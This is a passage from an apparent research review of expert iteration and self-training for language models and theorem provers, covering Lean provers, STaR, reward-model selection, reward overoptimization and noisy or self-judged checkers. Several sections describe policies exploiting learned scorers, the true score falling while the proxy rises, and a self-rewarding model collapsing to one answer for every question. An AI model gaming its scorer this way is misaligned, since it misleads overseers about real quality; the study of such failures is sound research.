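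For a prover with 32 billion parameters, the first stage supplied about 4,500 repairs and the second about 6,700, each mixed with an equal number of proofs that had worked the first time. With 64 attempts per problem and the same search procedure throughout, the original prover solved 46 of 660 Putnam problems, compared with 47 after the first stage and 63 after the second. The second stage raised the number solved from 94 to 109 on a set of 360 olympiad problems, but lowered it from 98 to 88 on 371 undergraduate textbook problems. The drop is small enough that chance may explain part of it.

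Another version of the same prover was trained on 43,000 of its own correct proofs and no repairs, which is close to one round of ordinary sampling and filtering. When both versions wrote every proof from scratch, the retrained version solved 28 Putnam problems in 64 attempts and the original solved 32. In 256 attempts, the retrained version solved 44 and the original solved 41. The training made almost no difference, perhaps because the proofs mostly repeated what the prover could already do.

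With 256 attempts and a learned guide for the search, the repair-trained prover solved 110 Putnam problems, a good result for its size but well below the strongest systems, which use far larger budgets. One of them solved 668 according to the leaderboard that Li and colleagues reproduce, though that count appears to include newer problems.

### Checking only the answer

Outside formal proof, the usual test compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the generated program on test cases. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the first kind of test in *STaR*, a version of the sample-and-filter loop in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, STaR reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning.

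Singh and colleagues ran a similar loop on larger models, using competition mathematics and programming problems. Later rounds helped in mathematics, though by less each time, while in programming nearly all the gain came in the first round and the second lowered the test score. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising in both cases, which suggests overfitting to the limited problem set. More sampling did not fully replace further rounds in mathematics, where a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, compared with 41.9% after three rounds.

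In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the model directly according to the rewards of its answers. On grade-school word problems, expert iteration did best in most cases, though the differences were modest. It also needed about as many samples as PPO, at most around a million, which is surprising because PPO learns from the wrong answers that expert iteration discards. They found that neither method explored much beyond the kinds of solution the model could already produce, which may explain why the choice of method mattered so little.

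In the more recent comparison in *ProofOptimizer*, the better method depends on the number of attempts. Starting from the second-round model, it compares policy-gradient training with a third round of expert iteration. With one attempt, policy-gradient training was far ahead on miniF2F, at 63.6% to 49.0%. With 32 attempts, expert iteration was slightly ahead on miniF2F and clearly ahead on the Putnam proofs, at 26.3% to 21.1%. A user who can check many candidates and keep the best might therefore prefer expert iteration, even though it does worse on a single attempt.

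### Why training levels off

The simplest reason for a plateau is that unsolved problems supply no training data, because the procedure discards failed searches. Polu and colleagues added 327 textbook and competition exercises to their training set and ran eight searches on each of them in every round. By the end, the program had solved 100. Polu and colleagues attribute the 227 unsolved problems to a lack of density, meaning too few problems of intermediate difficulty to lead from the solved ones to the rest.

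AlphaProof's variants fill this gap with easier problems close to the target. *STaR* instead gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked it for reasoning that led there, and trained on this reasoning as if there had been no hint. This raised the score on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. The hint provides training data for problems the model can't solve, but it may also encourage the model to justify an answer after the fact.

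Easy problems cause the opposite difficulty by contributing too many accepted answers. With 32 samples per problem, one that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 29 accepted answers, and one that it solves 10% of the time contributes about three, even though the model can improve by at most 10 percentage points on the first and 90 on the second. Singh and colleagues limited the imbalance by keeping at most ten answers per problem. Polu and colleagues removed duplicate proof steps across all rounds, which they found important for keeping the loop stable.

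Common errors are not always easy to fix. In the repair experiments, 25% of the larger prover's training errors came from one arithmetic tactic failing to find a contradiction. On hard test problems, the trained prover fixed this error only 0.07% of the time. It fixed another error about 4% of the time, though that error made up only 2.3% of the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that some error messages indicate a local fault with a reusable fix, while others mean that the whole proof plan is wrong.

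A fall in variety can also limit later rounds, because an expert that samples and filters needs some of its answers to be better than its usual one. The *ProofOptimizer* results give a rough measure of this, the difference between the best of 32 attempts and a single attempt. On miniF2F, the difference shrank from 38.6 points before training to 23.3 after three rounds of expert iteration and 7.3 after policy-gradient training. Part of that is a ceiling effect, since single attempts had become so good. On the Putnam proofs, which left plenty of room for improvement, expert iteration slightly widened the difference, from 16.6 to 18.1 points. Policy-gradient training cut it to 6.2 and left the best-of-32 score below its level at the start of that stage. The loss of variety seems to depend heavily on the training method, although expert iteration might have shown more of it after further rounds.

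### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. The average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 16% to about 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model's average is only about 61%.

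Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. The original models also tended to give fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems the original models could.

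One reply is that allowing many attempts also rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. On this measure, the trained model kept its lead on recent AIME problems even with many attempts. However, Yue and colleagues had read some of the original models' solutions to the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems, so guessing can't explain the whole effect.

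Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some tasks that the original model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the original model was weak. On some mathematics benchmarks where the original model was already strong, the success rate with many attempts stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have expected.

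The argument about guessing does not apply to formal proof, because Lean accepts only complete proofs. In formal proof, expert iteration has often helped with many attempts per problem as well as with one. Polu and colleagues found that the full training set raised the success rate on the miniF2F test problems from 25.9% to 29.6% with one attempt and from 33.6% to 36.6% with 64. Hubert and colleagues report that the final AlphaProof network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with far more search. But the fully trained *OptProver* solved slightly more miniF2F problems than its starting model with one attempt, and no more with 32.

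The inequality experiment shows why the word "new" is hard to justify. If the original model searched once per round for each of the 800 hardest statements, it failed about 6,400 times in a row. This makes an average success rate above 0.05% unlikely, but no amount of sampling could show that the rate was zero.

A more useful question is whether training makes a solution findable within a practical number of attempts. The retrained model found six proofs with the same number of searches, so in that sense it gained an ability. This is compatible with the limits of filtering on a single problem, because a network that learns to prove simpler inequalities may get better at the steps that harder ones need. Yue and colleagues show that such transfer isn't guaranteed and that training can make some rare solutions even rarer.

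### What the checkers leave out

A checker that only compares final answers rewards lucky guesses as well as sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this problem is worst when guessing is easy. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses is right half the time. Test cases for programs have a similar weakness, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

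A proof checker rules out invalid steps, but it doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. Li and colleagues give an example from optimization, where the task is to show that a sum of terms

u · log(u/v) − u + v

is never negative for positive u and v. Lean allows the prover to split off the v's and handle them separately. But with u = 1 and v = 2, the full expression is about 0.31 and the part without v is about −1.69, so a prover that tries to show that each part is nonnegative must fail. The *OptProver* team therefore added a further stage of training that favoured steps on completed proofs over valid steps whose continuations had used up the search budget. This raised the success rate with 32 attempts from 50% to 55.25%.

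Correct proofs can also be nearly unreadable. One system's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 IMO was 4,357 lines long and had 16 times as many characters as the version in ordinary language. *ProofOptimizer* therefore makes length part of the test, although a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand.

The most serious gap is that Lean checks the proof of the formal statement but not whether that statement expresses the intended problem. If a translator accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them and the checker will accept a trivial proof. The statement can also be correct but too easy. Polu and colleagues note that one of the two adapted IMO problems that their trained models solved was a much weaker version of the original.

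Bad translations do less damage in training than in testing. Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof on all 80 million statements, whether or not they were faithful translations, reasoning that a mistranslated problem is still a definite problem that the program can try to prove or disprove. The share of training statements that AlphaProof settled is therefore a poor measure of how many of the original million problems it could solve. For benchmarks, the team used statements that people had formalised by hand and a corrected version of miniF2F. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand after the organisers released them.

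## Language-model experiments with a learned or unreliable scorer

Most tasks have no checker like Lean, which never accepts an invalid proof. The expert must instead rely on a reward model, an imperfect test or the language model's own judgments, any of which can accept a wrong answer. A rising score alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement, so the most useful experiments also measure quality without using the scorer. Few of these experiments run for more than five rounds.

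### Reward models for answers and steps

Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of expert iteration with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured two kinds of error without using a reward model. The answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems for which the model's final answer was wrong. The reasoning error is the share of correct answers reached through at least one faulty step, as judged by people who read 200 solutions from each model.

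Besides the outcome reward model, the team trained a step reward model, mainly on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. The expert generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one this model scored highest and continued from there.

The table compares the rules for choosing training solutions. The last two columns show results when the program generated 96 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to choose among them.

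| Starting model | Solutions chosen for training | Answer error, one attempt | Answer error, 96 attempts | Reasoning error, 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | No further training | 54.3% | 27.8% | – |
| Prompted with five examples | Correct final answer | 36.4% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted with five examples | Best outcome score | 31.5% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Trained on human solutions | No further training | 41.1% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
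| Trained on human solutions | Correct final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Trained on human solutions | Best outcome score | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Trained on human solutions | Best step scores | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Choosing solutions for the training data with the outcome reward model worked better than choosing those with correct answers, even though only choosing with the reward model can include wrong answers. For the prompted model, the share of all problems answered correctly with sound reasoning rose from about 73% to 81%.

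A likely reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to check reasoning. It was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time and with labels of final-answer correctness 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step is probably easier for a network than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

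The reasoning error rates are much less certain than the answer error rates. If a mistake counts only when both human raters noticed it, the prompted model's reasoning error rate is 2.1% with the answer check and 2.6% with the outcome reward model. If one rater is enough, the rates are 22.8% and 8.4%. The outcome reward model's apparent improvement therefore comes from solutions on which the raters disagreed.

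The team also picked the best of the five rounds by its error on the test set. This makes every trained model look slightly better than it should and would hide a decline in the later rounds.

The reward model stayed fixed in the runs that began with human solutions. If the apprentice had copied its expert exactly, five rounds of best-of-96 sampling would have been equivalent to picking the best of about 8 billion samples. The reported results show no sign of such extreme selection. This calculation greatly overstates the pressure on the reward model because each round restarted from the same model, stopped training early and reused solutions from earlier rounds.

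### The gap between the learned score and true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for the point at which further selection does harm. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the team used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller model's score while tracking the gold score.

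The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This happened both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the change in the gold score:

d · (α − βd), where d² = log n − (n−1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original policy, α reflects the initial benefit, and β reflects the growing harm. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

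The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about n = 1,400. If the apprentice copied the expert exactly and the scorer stayed frozen, three rounds of best-of-11 would bring the apprentice close to the peak, and eleven rounds would leave it slightly worse than at the start. Nobody ran that loop in this study, and eleven rounds lie far beyond the range in which the formula was accurate.

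Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. In the reinforcement-learning runs, penalising this distance worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

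The fall in the gold score also implies that the scorer is systematically wrong about the answers that selection favours. If the learned score were the true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, selection would still raise quality, but by less than the score indicated. For instance, longer answers may be better among the training examples, and the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

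The gold score also comes from a learned model, so these experiments measure the gap between two reward models. People might have found faults that both models shared. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences between answers, without a separate reward model.

### Tree search with learned step scores

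Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, gave a language model an expert much like AlphaGo Zero's, a tree search in which a learned model scores unfinished solutions. They retrained both the scorer and the policy after each round.

The scorer's labels come from the search. A step counts as good if at least one path from it reaches the known answer. The value of a solution starts at 0, and each good step adds an equal share of the remaining distance to 1. In a three-step solution, the values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If no path from the second step reaches the answer, the value drops from 1/3 to 1/9.

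These labels depend on how well the program searches. A sound step gets a bad label if the program never reaches the right answer from there, and a faulty step gets a good label if a later path happens to reach it. But the policy trains only on complete solutions whose final answers match the known ones, so a bad step score mostly wastes search effort or favours one correct solution over another. It rarely puts a wrong answer into the training data, except where the program uses a language model to compare answers and that model makes a mistake.

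Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds with three language models and reported better results than with the filtering method of Singh and colleagues. They measured performance on benchmarks with known answers, independently of the step scores. Two rounds can show that the method works initially, but not where the gains stop.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes a longer experiment called rStar-Math. Its policy writes each step as an explanation and Python code, and steps whose code fails to run are discarded, though code can run without error and still compute the wrong quantity. Guan and colleagues retrained the policy and the step scorer over four rounds, starting from 747,000 problems. According to the survey, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 90.0% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and solved 53.3% of the AIME problems. Both results measure the accuracy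 of final answers, not of the step scores.

DeepSeek-AI (2025) tried similar methods while developing the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* and abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label steps reliably. They also expected the policy to exploit any learned step scorer, and retraining the scorer would have complicated the process. In tree search, text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so they had to limit the branches at each point, which could trap the search among poor solutions. The value model that guides each step of the search was also hard to train.

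They concluded that search with a trained value model can help answer questions, but that using it to improve the policy repeatedly remained a major challenge. Their main method was reinforcement learning with rule-based checks of final answers. They gave no measurements for the failed attempts, so it is hard to tell whether the method was flawed or was difficult to make work at that scale. rStar-Math suggests that repeated improvement through search can succeed on mathematics problems with known answers, where the program can discard bad solutions at the end.

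### Deliberately corrupted checkers

Adding errors to a reliable checker gives a cleaner test, because the researchers know which verdicts are wrong. Plesner and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each problem had three unit tests, which compare a program's outputs on given inputs with the correct ones. The team corrupted the test results during training, then evaluated the model on 90 other problems using uncorrupted test results.

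In the main experiment, each group of 16 attempts at a problem had a fixed probability of having all its results reversed. The table gives the average test score near the end of training, which lasted about 260 steps. A score of 1 means that every program passed every test. Before training, the model's best score was about 0.49.

| Chance of reversing a group | Average late score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
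|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Noise of up to 20% had little visible effect, though the intervals are consistent with a loss of nearly three points. Each row is based on four to six training runs, and the intervals include variation between runs but not between sets of problems. A smaller check on multiple-choice science questions also found almost no difference between clean training and 30% noise, but with only one run per setting.

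The model also received one signal that the noise never changed, a fixed penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. Early answers often ran out of space before reaching the code, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish and format an answer.

Random errors did more damage when they affected each attempt separately than when they affected a whole group of attempts together. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 when errors reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed individual attempts, and 0.854 when they reversed individual test results. The last two figures come from two runs each. With whole-group errors, the comparison between attempts in each group is either intact or exactly reversed, whereas separate errors scramble it.

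These runs used GRPO, a policy-gradient method, so the numbers don't transfer directly to sample-and-filter expert iteration, which only imitates accepted attempts. For an accept-or-reject checker that errs 20% of the time, the filtering formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4 in each round, so accuracy would rise from 50% to 80% and then 94%. The factor falls to 1.5 at a 40% error rate and to 1 at 50%, where accuracy would not improve.

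The basic finding therefore carries over, since random errors below 50% slow the loop's improvement but don't reverse it. The effect of grouping errors probably doesn't carry over, because if the program pools all accepted attempts, the average proportion of correct to wrong ones is the same whether errors occur separately or in groups. Grouped errors would still make the data less reliable, because a problem whose scores are reversed contributes only wrong answers in that round.

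False acceptances and false rejections affect filtering differently. If the checker rejects 30% of correct attempts and accepts 5% of wrong ones, filtering multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by 14. If it rejects 5% of correct attempts and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the factor is about 3.2. Plesner and colleagues varied the two rates separately, but with the noise they used, swapping the rates left the training signal essentially unchanged, so their runs can't show which kind of error is worse.

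They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best true score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the true score fell to 0.652 by the end, while the score the judge assigned kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but a lower proportion of the results the smaller judge accepted were correct.

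This resembles the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Each judge had only one run, and the judge's score came from the training problems while the true score came from the test problems. The true score can also fall without a faulty judge, as it did for another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which dropped from 0.658 to 0.505 when it trained on the real test results.

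### Why some studies find that noise is harmful

Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a very different conclusion in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a response to an earlier report that Qwen models could learn mathematics even from incorrect rewards. Egashira and colleagues also observed plateaus and collapses, in their case with systematic errors.

The difference between random and systematic error explains part of this disagreement. Plesner and colleagues added errors at random, so the model could not learn which wrong answers would pass. The small judge's falling score is consistent with this explanation, because a language model's mistakes tend to be systematic.

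Whether a checker repeats its mistakes doesn't explain all the results. The controlled experiments used only random corruption, yet the harm depended on whether errors affected whole groups, and it became severe at 40% corruption. The two judges differed in both the number and the kind of their errors. Studies also differ in subject, model and evaluation, which Plesner and colleagues give as a reason not to compare their results directly with Cai and colleagues' results in mathematics. A decisive test would hold the rates of false acceptance and false rejection constant and vary only whether the checker repeats its mistakes.

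### Models that judge themselves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* uses no outside labels in training. Its main experiments use puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from their statements. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the researchers could measure true accuracy without relying on the model's verdicts.

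The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. It then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, a variation on filtering that also makes rejected answers less likely. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved up to eight. The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy, 2–3 people | Accuracy, 6–8 people | Accuracy, all puzzles | Solved within 32 attempts |
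|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| One self-judged round | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 74.2% | 20.3% | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% | 78.8% |
| One round with exact labels | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% | – |
| One self-judged round, then one with exact labels | 82.4% | 30.2% | 53.2% | – |

The overall gains over the three rounds were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The last gain is doubtful because the researchers tried four thresholds for accepting a solution in the third round, and the table shows the best result. The other three thresholds gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the second-round result. Choosing the threshold by test accuracy also reintroduces a little information from the correct answers.

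Self-judgment raised the model's accuracy with one attempt by 13 points but barely changed the share of puzzles it solved within 32 attempts. The model therefore solves the larger puzzles more often, but it could usually find those solutions before if it had enough attempts.

The model's verdicts were poor at first. In a test with 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round, it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong ones. Training on its own verdicts had made them more accurate, which goes against the simplest argument that a closed loop can only repeat its mistakes. However, the model would still use the nine wrong solutions it accepted as good examples, and the sample is small.

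The benefit varied with the size of the model. A one-billion-parameter version improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter version improved from 47.5% to 51.1% with simple verdicts and to 52.8% when it could criticise and revise its solutions, close to the 53.6% it reached with exact labels. In 100 examples from the four-billion-parameter model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions but made 12 correct ones wrong.

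The same model improved much less when trained on broader mathematics data, gaining 1.6 points on one set of competition problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables. Many of the training questions had no answer that a program could check, so the researchers couldn't determine how much of the shortfall came from incorrect verdicts.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a simpler form of self-judgment in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They had a model answer each mathematics question many times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. Early in training, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. With prolonged training, accuracy could collapse, because the model learned to get a perfect reward by giving the same answer to every question.

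Exact filtering on separate problems wouldn't produce that collapse. Suppose a model is right in 45% of its attempts, and its most common answer is correct on 60% of problems. Keeping only the most common answer would raise its accuracy to 60% in one round, and later rounds would change nothing. The collapse requires a single network that answers every question and can learn a shortcut that works for all of them, which this calculation leaves out. A few rounds of filtering may be less exposed to this than long reinforcement learning, but the scorer offers no protection once the shortcut appears.

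### Improving the scorer during the loop

Uesato and colleagues retrained the outcome reward model in the runs that began with the prompted model. They did not retrain it in the runs that began with the model trained on human solutions, because preliminary tests showed that retraining made no significant difference. This suggests that a fixed reward model can remain useful for several rounds on easy arithmetic problems, where its scores mostly match the quality of the reasoning.

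Gao and colleagues estimated the possible benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If training covers a total distance d with k equally spaced reward models, the final gold score should be higher by

β · d · log k

than with a single reward model. Going from one reward model to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. The calculation assumes that each new model is as reliable around the current policy as the original was around the first. They didn't test it, and they expected it to fail when the steps between retrainings became too small.

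*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies retraining to written mathematical proofs, for which a correct final answer isn't enough. Human experts first graded proofs, and DeepSeek's researchers trained a verifier to find errors and match those grades. Because a verifier can give the right grade while reporting an error that doesn't exist, they trained another model to check the reported errors. They then trained the proof-writing model on the verifier's scores. As its proofs became harder to judge, they ran many verifications of each one and used the results to label new training data for the verifier.

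Experts therefore provided the ground-truth labels at first, but automatic labels replaced theirs in the last two rounds. Like other repeated verdicts, these labels can't correct an error that both models always miss. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition using a lot of computation per problem, which is strong evidence that the process can produce a capable prover. This result doesn't measure how far the verifier's scores were from the correct ones in each round.

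The puzzle experiments allow a more direct comparison between using exact labels early and late in training. In one series, Gemma 3 4B trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. Accuracy was 53.3% both with exact labels in both stages and with self-judgment followed by exact labels. Exact labels followed by self-judgment gave 48.0% at best, and self-judgment in both stages gave 44.8%.

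A poor first round therefore did no measurable harm when exact labels came afterwards. This fits the theoretical advantage of labelling the current policy's answers. But the later puzzles were also harder, so the exact labels may have helped more because the model's own verdicts were worse there. Using the same puzzles in both stages would distinguish between the two explanations.
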